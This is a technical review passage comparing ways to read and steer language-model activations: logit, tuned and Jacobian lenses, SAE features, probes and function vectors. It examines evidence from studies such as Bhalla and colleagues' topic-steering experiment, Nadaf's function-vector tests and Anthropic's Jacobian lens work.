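In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) apply the same least-squares inverse to a model's weights to stop it from reproducing passages it has memorised. They derive the fraction of a requested score change that an edit achieves, which is two thirds in the example above. The average of this fraction over a vocabulary is the number of dimensions divided by the number of tokens, or about 1.5% for GPT2-small and 13% for Llama2-7b. When the fraction is below one half, another token's score can rise by more than the chosen token's.

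The shortfall seems to matter in practice. Hakimi and colleagues tried to suppress memorised passages in the open model OLMo-7B and sampled 21 outputs for each passage. In all 28 cases where the typical fraction was below 5%, at least one output still reproduced the passage. Where the fraction was 20% or more, at least one output did so in 43% of cases. The passages also differed in other ways, so the fraction may not explain the whole gap. A larger request can compensate for the shortfall, but it also moves the scores of other tokens further.

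Inverting a real unembedding matrix exactly is numerically unstable, so Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions that the matrix represents most weakly. As a result, mapping an activation to scores and back can change it even without an edit. For the logit lens, this error was 0.005% of the activation's length in Llama2-7b, 22% in GPT2-small and 52% in Gemma2-2b. For SAEs, it was 38% in Gemma2-2b and 164% in GPT2-small. Text generated from these unedited reconstructions was still about as coherent as normal.

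### The experiment

The original experiments used GPT2-small, Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b. Bhalla and colleagues chose ten topics that are easy to detect in text: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of these, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", because a prompt with one correct answer would leave no room for steering. Each model generated 30 tokens per prompt while the edit was active.

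Bhalla and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared in the output, and they call the share of successes the intervention success rate. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to words related to the topic, which can rise even when none of those words appears.

Since $\alpha$ means something different for each method, they compared edits by their size relative to the original activation:

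$$\text{edit distance} = \frac{\lVert \hat x' - x\rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

The edit in the worked example has a distance of 1.67, larger than any in the printed sample outputs. In those outputs, readable text about yoga came from distances between 0.4 and 0.9.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measures damage by having Llama3.1-8b score each output from 1 to 10 for "just grammar and comprehension". It treats a score within one point of the model's normal average as acceptable. The revised version also checks this judge against human ratings. But the judge's instructions are narrow, and text can score well without making much sense. In one sample, Gemma2-2b had to complete a sentence about the speaker's coolest wildlife sighting. With an SAE feature for yoga turned up, it described a yoga class in a tree, and the output scored 6.

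### Success, coherence and prompting

The two lenses made the topic word appear most often at every edit distance. SAEs had moderate success. Steering vectors and probes worked better at higher strengths on GPT2-small and Llama2-7b, but had almost no effect on Gemma2-2b. Every probe had classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy, so on Gemma2-2b the topic was easy to decode along directions that barely controlled the output. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and steering vectors had picked up accidental patterns in their ChatGPT-written training sentences.

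Lens edits gave the best tradeoff between coherence and success on GPT2-small and Llama2-7b. While staying within one point of normal coherence, they succeeded about 50% of the time on GPT2-small and 60% on Llama2-7b. Coherence fell more sharply with edit distance for the lenses than for any other method, but a lens needs a smaller edit to get the same effect, so it is more useful to compare coherence with success than with edit distance.

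Prompting the model to talk constantly about the topic worked better still. It gave more coherent text at high success rates, and its success rate approached 100% as outputs grew longer. This comparison depends mostly on Llama2-7b, the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions. GPT2-small could not follow such a prompt, and Gemma2-2b followed it less reliably.

The revised version adds three features that are more complex than the presence of a word. One is writing in French, which the logit lens could not be used for because its features are single tokens and no token stands for French text in general. Raising the score of "French" would at best make the model mention French. Bhalla and colleagues see the same problem with properties that matter for safety, such as truthfulness and bias. They conclude that lenses give faithful explanations of simple features but are unlikely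 to be effective for steering in real applications.

### What a word count measures

The success rates above appear to contradict Barez and colleagues' view that the logit lens and tuned lens have little use for intervention. But both could be right if lens edits are good at making a word appear and poor at changing anything else.

The experiment's design gives reason to suspect this. A lens edit raises the score of a particular token, and the test checks whether that word appears. A steering vector made from sentences about coffee might instead lead the model to write about espresso and cafés, which would count as a failure if the word "coffee" never appeared. The sample outputs show a similar asymmetry when the intervention is too strong. Every method ended in endless repetition, but only the lenses repeated words related to yoga, while a steering vector repeated "initially". The coherence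 threshold excludes most of this gibberish, but an otherwise ordinary sentence containing one stray "yoga" can pass.

*MicroLens* (2026) distinguishes between making a model produce a word and changing the facts it works from. In one experiment, the researchers added a direction at the last token to push the model towards another country's capital. The logit-lens direction made the target the top prediction for 90% of 79 prompts from layer 7 onwards, while the Jacobian-lens direction worked only from layer 28. The paper's explanation is that the logit-lens direction travels along the residual stream almost unchanged until it reaches the output, where the model turns it into the word. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the country at its own position in the prompt, so that later layers had to work out a new answer. For this they recommend the Jacobian lens, whose directions succeeded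 in the middle layers. Bhalla and colleagues tested only whether an edit could make the model produce a word.

The lens edit adds the same direction for every prompt, so it could succeed even if the lens misread the original activation. Success shows that adding the lens's direction for "yoga" makes the model write about yoga, which is a form of causal fidelity, but not that the model was using what the lens read before the edit.

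Billa provides further evidence that steering towards a single word depends on alignment with the output. He built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, and measured how accurately the logit lens read the correct answer at its best layer. This accuracy predicted how much a steering vector could raise the target answer's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. When he compared five less uniform tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. He attributes the weaker correlation to differences in format and in the number of possible answers.

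This fits his argument that added vectors act through the model's own unembedding matrix. In three models, a steering vector's effect correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with the vector's score for the target token under that matrix. A direction made by inverting the matrix has a built-in advantage on any such test, including Billa's, which measures the probability of a single next token.

Steering experiments outside lens research show that word counts can rise as text gets worse. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes attempts to steer models towards explaining things by analogy. At moderate strengths, markers such as "imagine" and "similar to" rose from none to between one and three. At a strength of 2, one vector made a Gemma model write "imagine" 37 to 40 times, while a judge's quality scores fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 out of 5. By word count alone, this would be the best result in the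 experiment. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which also steers towards particular words, has its judge look for a real shift in meaning and give no credit for a single mention of the target.

The lenses might still keep their lead under a better measure. Repeating Bhalla and colleagues' comparison with such a judge would test this directly. Until then, the 50% and 60% success rates are best read as how often an edit inserts a chosen word into fairly fluent text.

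### Coherence costs in newer models

Most of the models in the original comparison are several generations old, but the main trade-off has held up in somewhat newer ones. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) uses language-model judges to compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Steering methods that successfully introduced a concept caused large losses in fluency and instruction following. Prompting and fine-tuning produced more relevant and more fluent text. However, they did worse than steering at removing a concept, and Bhalla and colleagues used their word topics to test only additions. Prompting's advantage may therefore not extend to making a model avoid something.

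*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates 23 methods on Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model, and scores the losses in instruction following and fluency separately. These are four of its results on the kind of data the methods were fitted to:

| Method | Concept gain | Instruction following lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (a steering method) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
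| Prompt steering | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Simple prompt steering | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The simple prompt introduced the concept most strongly and did not harm fluency, but it made the model much worse at following instructions. A judge that scored only grammar and comprehension would have missed this. Bhalla and colleagues' own prompt, which told models to talk about one topic constantly, may have had the same problem. The table also shows that a steering method can now beat prompting overall, although linear probes remain weak.

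It is less clear whether steering gets easier as models grow. For most methods, Bhalla and colleagues saw better trade-offs in their larger and more capable models. In the Pythia family, Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no gain beyond 2.8 billion. But *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* finds that steering methods become less effective as models get larger. The results may differ partly because Billa measured the probability of one token, while the later study evaluated whole passages.

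### Why the SAE edits did worse

Bhalla and colleagues found that lenses and SAEs edit activations in almost unrelated directions, even when both succeed. They compared the average change each method made for each topic using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the logit lens and SAEs was −0.039 on GPT2-small and 0.052 on Gemma2-2b. On GPT2-small, the similarity was 0.8 between the two lenses and 0.68 between steering vectors and probes.

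They suggest that lenses pick out information about the next token, while SAEs, probes and steering vectors are biased towards the tokens the model has already processed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a related distinction between directions for reading a concept and directions for adding it. Reconstruction error could also explain the result, because the change they averaged is the full difference between the edited activation and the original. On GPT2-small, the SAE's error was larger than the activation, so much of the measured direction may have had nothing to do with the topic.

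The SAE labels were also sometimes inaccurate. Bhalla and colleagues picked features from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features labelled automatically by language models. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans and coffee beans, so raising its activation only sometimes made the model mention coffee. Such labels are usually based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which may not reliably indicate how the feature affects the output.

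Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on Gemma 2 models. They found that many features respond to particular words in the input, others promote particular words in the output, and few do both. One feature at layer 8 responded strongly to "primary". Raising it moderately had no useful effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Raising a feature at layer 22 that promoted forms of "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

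To find features of the second kind, they amplified each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted the words that the logit lens associates with it. They call this the output score. It was near zero for most features in the first half of the network and high mainly in the last third. About 60% of features scored below 0.01.

Their first measure of success again counted the same logit-lens words that define the output score, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Stronger evidence comes from AxBench, a steering benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. On Gemma-2-9B-it, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Directions that promote the right words therefore seem to steer better even when the evaluation does more than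 count those words.

These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement Arad and colleagues report, which is relative to the lower SAE scores in the original AxBench paper. The filtered averages also cover only features that passed the filter, so they don't show how to steer towards a concept whose feature failed. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers. Still, the way Bhalla and colleagues chose features probably contributed to their poor results with SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that another common approach, picking the features most correlated with the desired behaviour, also misses some of the best features for steering.

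SAEs have a clearer advantage on tasks like the French one, because their features don't have to correspond to single tokens. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) describes switching a Gemma model's output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French by changing one SAE feature. For French and Spanish, edits in layers 29 to 36 best preserved the meaning. The French outputs were the least similar in meaning to the English prompts, averaging 0.395 compared with 0.509 for Chinese. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) notes that researchers usually choose layers for such edits by manual search or rules of thumb, and that many of the SAEs they use were trained mostly on English text.

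## Function vectors: steering that the lenses cannot read

Inverting a lens produces a direction that promotes one chosen word. A function vector is a direction that makes a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of the word in the prompt. The same vector must turn "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small", so it cannot work by promoting a fixed answer. If it steers reliably but the answers do not show up when a lens is applied to it, then lens readouts leave out something that matters for control.

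Models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues showed in 2023 that such examples create a task-specific direction in the activations. Todd and colleagues then built function vectors from attention heads identified with causal tests. Da Silva and colleagues later tested 36 models and found that the method's reliability varies substantially between model families.

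*Steerable but Not Decodable*, a 2026 study by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, uses a simpler recipe. For antonyms, he took 15 words and wrote two prompts for each. One shows five solved examples and then asks for the opposite of the word, while the other only asks. The function vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations at the last token:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{without examples}}\big]$$

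Both sets of prompts contain the same 15 words, so most of what is specific to each word cancels out, leaving the effect of having seen the examples. He then added the vector to the last token's activation in new prompts without examples. He tried eight strengths at different layers and reported the best combination, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

### Twelve tasks and six models

The tasks range from antonyms, capitals and English–Spanish translation to plurals, first letters and reversing the sentiment of a sentence. Nadaf tested them on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. He phrased each task in eight ways, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =", and tested whether a vector made with one phrasing worked on the other seven. That gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 over all tasks and models. These are some of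 the accuracies for the base version of Llama:

| Task | No examples | Five examples | Steered, same phrasing | Steered, other phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Capital of a country | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% |

Most vectors lost little accuracy on a new phrasing. A vector that worked well on its own phrasing usually worked well on others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 depending on the model. How closely two phrasings' vectors pointed in the same direction barely helped predict transfer accuracy, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variance after accounting for the task.

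Results also depended heavily on the model. When the task was to name the category a thing belongs to, average accuracy was 8.5% on base Llama and 90.2% on base Gemma. Across tasks, steering worked best where the model already had some success without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities a model already has rather than teaching it new ones.

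### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the answer but steering failed. He applied the lens to prompts without examples or added vectors, and checked whether the first token of the correct answer was among the lens's top ten at any layer. He counted the lens and the steering as successful if their accuracy exceeded 10%. The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

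| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The pattern he had predicted occurred 3 times, and the opposite pattern 10 times. In base Llama, for example, adding a vector at layer 4 gave the right capital 88% of the time with the best phrasing, while the lens's accuracy did not exceed 5.6% at any layer.

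His explanation is that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. In base Llama, the best layer for adding a vector was about layer 11 of 32 on average. When answers became readable at all, they did so a median of 12 layers after the best steering layer. He also applied the unembedding matrix to the vectors. Even for vectors with over 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday", and on average no more than 3.5% were correct answers in any model. The first-letter vector was a partial exception, since about 82% of its top tokens in base Llama were single characters, though not the right ones.

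The instruction account is plausible, and the way the vectors are made almost guarantees part of it. A single vector that works for every country cannot hold each country's capital, so at most it could promote capitals in general.

The comparison with the lens is weaker evidence. At a model's last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's own next-token prediction. Without examples, base Llama output the right capital only 8% of the time, so a lens that rarely shows the capital may be reading the model's prediction correctly. The function vector changes that prediction, so lens readings from unsteered runs don't show that the answer was unreadable during steering.

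In a follow-up, Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs. For capitals in base Llama, its accuracy still never exceeded 7.8%. He takes this as a sign that the vector works by redirecting attention or the MLP layers without leaving a readable trace. But if the capital were the first token the steered model generated, the lens should decode it by the last layer. The gap between steering and lens accuracy may arise because steering counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in about five generated tokens, whereas the lens has to decode it as the very next token.

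This scoring is especially generous for the first-letter task, which accounts for 3 of the 10 cases. Only the capitalisation task appears to have used case-sensitive matching, so for the word "apple", any output containing "a" or "A" would count as correct, including "apple" itself. The largest gap in the study, 96% for steering against 4.7% for the lens, comes from the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Llama.

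In the steered runs, lenses can sometimes read a function vector's effect. When the instruction-tuned Mistral had to name an object's colour, adding the vector raised the lens's accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that function vectors in Mistral write answers in a form the unembedding matrix can read, while those in Llama and Gemma act less directly. But the pattern is not consistent across tasks, since the lens's accuracy for capitals rose by only 7.8 percentage points in the same Mistral model.

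The count of 3 in 72 also depends on how steering is scored. The stated criterion for successful steering is average accuracy over the eight phrasings, but the published counts match only if one uses the best phrasing. With averages, the same accuracies give 9 cases of steering without a readable answer and 8 of a readable answer without steering. Three of those 8 involve reversing sentiment, where the lens only had to choose between positive and negative and could pass the 10% threshold by guessing. Using the best phrasing may be fairer, since the lens scores also look like best cases (5.6% is 5 of the 90 countries, as a single phrasing would give). Still, readable answers without successful steering may be more common than the published count suggests.

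### Would a better decoder have found the answers?

To check whether the logit lens had missed answers stored along other directions, Nadaf trained a restricted tuned lens that rescales each number in the activation and adds an offset:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This lens brought only 1 of 14 cases above the 10% threshold, raising the reading for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%. This test has 14 cases rather than 10, apparently because it scores sentiment reversal differently.

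Unlike the matrix in a full tuned lens, a diagonal map cannot rotate the activation. For Llama, it has about 8,000 parameters per layer, compared with nearly 17 million for the full matrix. This restriction makes a failure to find the answer a weaker negative result, because a less capable decoder rules out less when it fails. Nadaf argues that it makes the result stronger. He also trained the lens to minimise squared error rather than KL divergence, and the layers with the largest corrections tended to become less readable.

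A full affine lens can do much better on some prompts. Billa trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens, and at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B this raised accuracy on geography questions from 26.0% to 69.8%. But that model answered 60% of the questions correctly. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so even a perfect one should not show the capital when the model will not output it. A better test would be to run a full tuned lens on prompts where steering succeeded.

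Nadaf's other check avoids this problem by training a two-layer probe on the correct answers. The probe succeeded if it ranked the answer in its top ten on at least 10% of new inputs and beat a control probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. It did so in 5 of the 10 cases. The clearest success was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the logit lens reached 8.1%, the probe 91.2% and the control 34.6%. There, the activation contained the letter in a form the logit lens could not read. The weakest success was capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probe reached 11.8%.

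He describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder he tried, but the probe was poorly suited to most of them. Three concern the colours of objects, and with only about eight possible colours, almost any ten guesses will include the right one. The control probes therefore scored between 88% and 99%, which left no room for a real probe to beat them. In base Gemma, the plain logit lens found the right colour 72.9% of the time, even though the probe test again detected nothing.

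Another case is synonyms, where many test answers would never have appeared in training. The probe learns its output layer from scratch, so it has little chance of naming a word it has never seen as an answer. This may also be why it scored 0% on plurals in both versions of Gemma, where the logit lens scored 80% and 90%. By the same reasoning, the probe's 39.6% on capitals at layer 2 of base Llama is surprising, and someone should replicate it before concluding that the capital is already present at that layer.

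All of these tests use the decoder to look for the answer. If function vectors carry instructions, a decoder that writes text might do better, because it could report that the model is about to name a capital without identifying which one. Nadaf did not test such a decoder. Even if its description were correct, it would be an open question whether editing it to "name the currency" would change the task the model performs.

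### When the logit lens does predict steering

These results seem to contradict Billa, who found that logit-lens accuracy strongly predicts how well steering works. The two studies make their vectors differently and define success differently:

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| What the vector contrasts | Prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers | The same prompts with and without solved examples |
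| What counts as success | One fixed answer becomes more probable | The right answer to each prompt appears |
| Where the vector works best | Layers 22 to 24 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B | About layer 11 of 32 in base Llama, on average |
| What the lens reads | Prompts the model mostly answers correctly | Prompts the model often cannot answer without examples |

Billa's vectors push the model towards a fixed answer near the end of the network, where little processing remains. In one demonstration, he steered prompts about London towards Paris in Gemma-2-2B. When he steered at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect. The logit lens's accuracy was 20% at layer 22 and zero at layer 13.

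He also found that a trained probe's accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. A linear probe classified prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. An early function vector can work because the later layers use it to compute an answer, whereas an answer vector added early has to persist through those layers.

The studies conflict over how far the rule extends. Billa advises that if a concept's logit-lens accuracy stays below 5% at every layer, steering with a difference of averages will have a negligible effect. Function vectors are also differences of averages, yet in four of Nadaf's cases the lens was below 5% while steering with the best phrasing reached 40% to 96%. Two of these are first-letter cases, whose scoring is doubtful, but the other two, categories and object colours in base Llama, still reached 40% and 48%.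 The rule therefore looks reliable for pushing a model towards a particular next word but not for changing the task it performs.

Even for single words, the correlation depends partly on concepts that the lens cannot read and that steering cannot move. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation drops to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stays at 0.84 or higher on three Qwen and Llama models. Gender is one exception to the correlation. The lens's accuracy was 50%, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 1.2 percentage points, which Billa attributes to the probability already being about 40%.

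Both studies find that steering tends to work where the model is already capable. Nadaf finds a correlation between unsteered and steered accuracy. In Billa's data, the lens's accuracy was between 47% and 95% on prompts the model answered correctly, and at most 17% on those it got wrong. Part of the lens's predictive power may therefore come from measuring how well the model can answer the prompts.

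A readout can also help researchers choose where to steer, as when they choose a layer with the logit lens. REAL (ICLR 2026) uses a trained readout to choose which modules to steer. For this purpose, the readout only has to rank possible locations well, and the steering direction can come from elsewhere.

### Readable commitment without control

The opposite failure, in which a readout works but steering does not, appears in an experiment by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model reasoned in text and then chose left, right, up or down. They interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced a choice, and measured how decided the model was from the probabilities $\pi$ of the four moves:

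$$\text{decisiveness} = 1 - \frac{H(\pi)}{\log 4}$$

Decisiveness is 0 when all four moves are equally likely, where the entropy $H$ is greatest, and 1 when the model assigns all the probability to one move. A nonlinear readout of the activations at up to 12 of the most recent reasoning tokens predicted this score with a rank correlation of 0.771. Much of that correlation could be achieved without the activations, since a baseline using the length of the reasoning reached 0.644.

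Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by editing the same activations. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Swapping in a low-dimensional part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the activations for the whole window produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

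The readout predicts how concentrated the model's move probabilities are, while the edits are meant to change which move is most likely. The probabilities can be equally concentrated on left or right, so a readout can predict concentration well without containing a direction for "left". A direct test of causal fidelity would edit the activations to raise or lower the readout's prediction, then check whether the probabilities became more or less concentrated.

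The main experiment also had no steering direction already known to change the move at this site. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the chosen direction was wrong or no single direction there could have worked. The low success rate from replacing the whole window suggests the location was part of the problem. The model can still attend to earlier reasoning, and its preferred move had typically settled about halfway through.

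The move itself was easy to change through text. Okcu and colleagues appended a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

### A direction that both reads and steers

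Choosing a direction by how well it separates two outcomes can work when the goal is to switch the model between those outcomes. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for such a direction for a model's output language. He collected activations from 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they varied, and picked the one that best separated the two languages at each layer.

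In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 with a strength of 5 (five times the average gap between the languages) raised the share of Chinese characters in responses to English prompts to 99.4%. With random edits of the same size, the share was 2.7%. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for random edits. The method also switched responses between English and Spanish, so it does not depend on a change of script. Steering also worked in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but random edits to that model's late layers sometimes changed the language too.

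The share of Chinese characters is a poor measure of whether a response makes sense. Steering at the last layer of either model tended to produce repetitive text. A weaker edit at layer 17 of Qwen gave 94.9% Chinese characters with little repetition, and Srivastav's samples from such settings are mostly fluent.

When Qwen received Chinese prompts, deleting the direction in early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in its output at the normal 89.0%. Deleting it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. Adding a direction at a middle layer can therefore control the output even when the model's normal output doesn't depend on that direction there.

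## The Jacobian lens: fitting a readout to average causal effect

The lenses described so far read an activation through the model's output matrix, sometimes after applying a map trained to match the final prediction. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, which instead starts from how an activation affects the output. It gives each token in the vocabulary one vector per layer, which researchers can use both to read activations and to change them.

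### From one Jacobian to an average

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For a function that turns several numbers into several others, row $i$ and column $j$ give how fast output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Take the function $f(a,b) = (ab,\ a)$:

$$J(a,b) = \begin{pmatrix} b & a \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $a=2$ and $b=3$, raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. At $b=-3$, the same change lowers the first output by 0.03. A Jacobian therefore describes a function only near one point. Averaging the two tables gives

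$$\bar J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The effect of $a$ on the first output cancels because its sign depends on $b$. The effect of $a$ on the second output remains because it is the same at both points.

In a transformer, the input is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the outputs are the final-layer activations at that position and every later one. Gurnee and colleagues compute these derivatives by backpropagation, the same algorithm that developers use to train the model. They then average over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ and a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each:

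$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging over prompts and source positions is meant to isolate the general tendency. Including later tokens lets the lens detect words the model may output eventually but not next, such as a rhyme planned for the end of a line.

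The result is one square matrix per layer, which goes in front of the usual unembedding step:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation on open Qwen and Gemma models, confirmed that the two readouts match exactly in this case. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a change to an activation reaches the output unaltered. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where the two lenses agree closely, but poor in earlier layers.

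Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse which directions survive the averaging. The strength with which the averaged matrix transmits a unit direction $v$ is a product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The topic of a document should score high on $\rho_\tau$ because it affects many later tokens in a similar way. A rule such as "today is opposite day" changes how the model processes other features, which lowers their consistency across contexts. If a direction has large effects that differ from prompt to prompt, they can cancel out in the average, as the effect of $a$ on the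 first output did above.

### An estimate rather than a trained map

Gurnee and colleagues compute the Jacobian lens by measuring derivatives and averaging them, without minimising a loss or using labels or a target output. The lens still belongs with learned decoders because its entries come from running the trained model on a sample of text, and a different sample gives a different matrix. The matrix is also the same size as the tuned lens's.

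The Jacobian lens needs no training, but it is slow to compute because each row of the matrix needs its own backward pass. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took about 11 hours on one A40 GPU to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts, and they estimate about 110 hours for 1,000. But Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses on their tests, and that more prompts brought modest gains.

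An average derivative can also differ from a regression slope. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) contrasts a Jacobian, which predicts the effect of a small change at one point, with least squares, which finds the best linear prediction over a whole distribution. For example, if $y = x^3$ and $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3, an example of Stein's lemma. If $x$ is only ever −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the line has a slope of 1.

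Ostrow and colleagues use the same point to criticise an analysis by Yan and colleagues that treats the Jacobian lens as approximately a least-squares map. The analysis assumes that activations are normally distributed, but real activations include a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Regression can also pick up correlations that aren't causal. If attention brings information about spiders to the last position from elsewhere in the prompt, an activation that tends to occur with that information can help predict the output without affecting it. The derivative of the output with respect to that activation measures only effects that pass through the activation.

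### Why the tuned lens can miss the spider

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model can first work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Training a map to match the model's final output penalizes it for showing an intermediate concept such as "spider". Suppose the model ends by giving "8" a probability of 90% and "spider" almost none. If a readout puts half its probability on "spider" and divides the rest in the same proportions as the model, it halves the probability of every other word. Its KL divergence from the model's output is then about 1 bit, compared with zero for a readout that matches the model. Training therefore favors a tuned lens that predicts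 "8" from the earliest layer it can.

It may be able to do so early, because a linear map adds up separate pieces of evidence. Information about legs can raise the scores of small numbers, and information about spiders can raise "8" above the others, even if the model has not yet combined the two.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lenses on a similar two-step prompt, where the unspoken concept is Mars and the answer is "red". They number layers by percentage of depth. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward, though "Mars" appears lower in its list at some layers.

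They also found that the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in the first third of the network. In those layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from its learned offset, which is the same for every input. This supports the suspicion that the common words Gupta and colleagues saw in early tuned-lens readouts came from the lens rather than the model, although the two groups tested different models.

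### A systematic comparison

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the lenses more broadly. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that is absent from the input and differs from the predicted output. The sets cover two-step questions, the order of arithmetic operations, multilingual prompts, planned rhymes, typos and associations. They scored each lens by the concept's best rank across layers. In the other tests, they deleted or swapped the concept's vector in the model, or compared each readout with the model's next-token probabilities.

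| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the unspoken concept | Best on all six sets | Second | Last |
| Effect of deleting the concept's vector on two-step questions | Largest | About half as large | About half as large |
| Getting the implied new answer by exchanging concepts | Most often | Less often | Less often |
| Matching the model's next-token probabilities | Worst in most layers | Intermediate | Best at every layer |

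The Jacobian lens was modestly better than the logit lens at finding concepts on two-step questions and associations, and substantially better on the other four sets.

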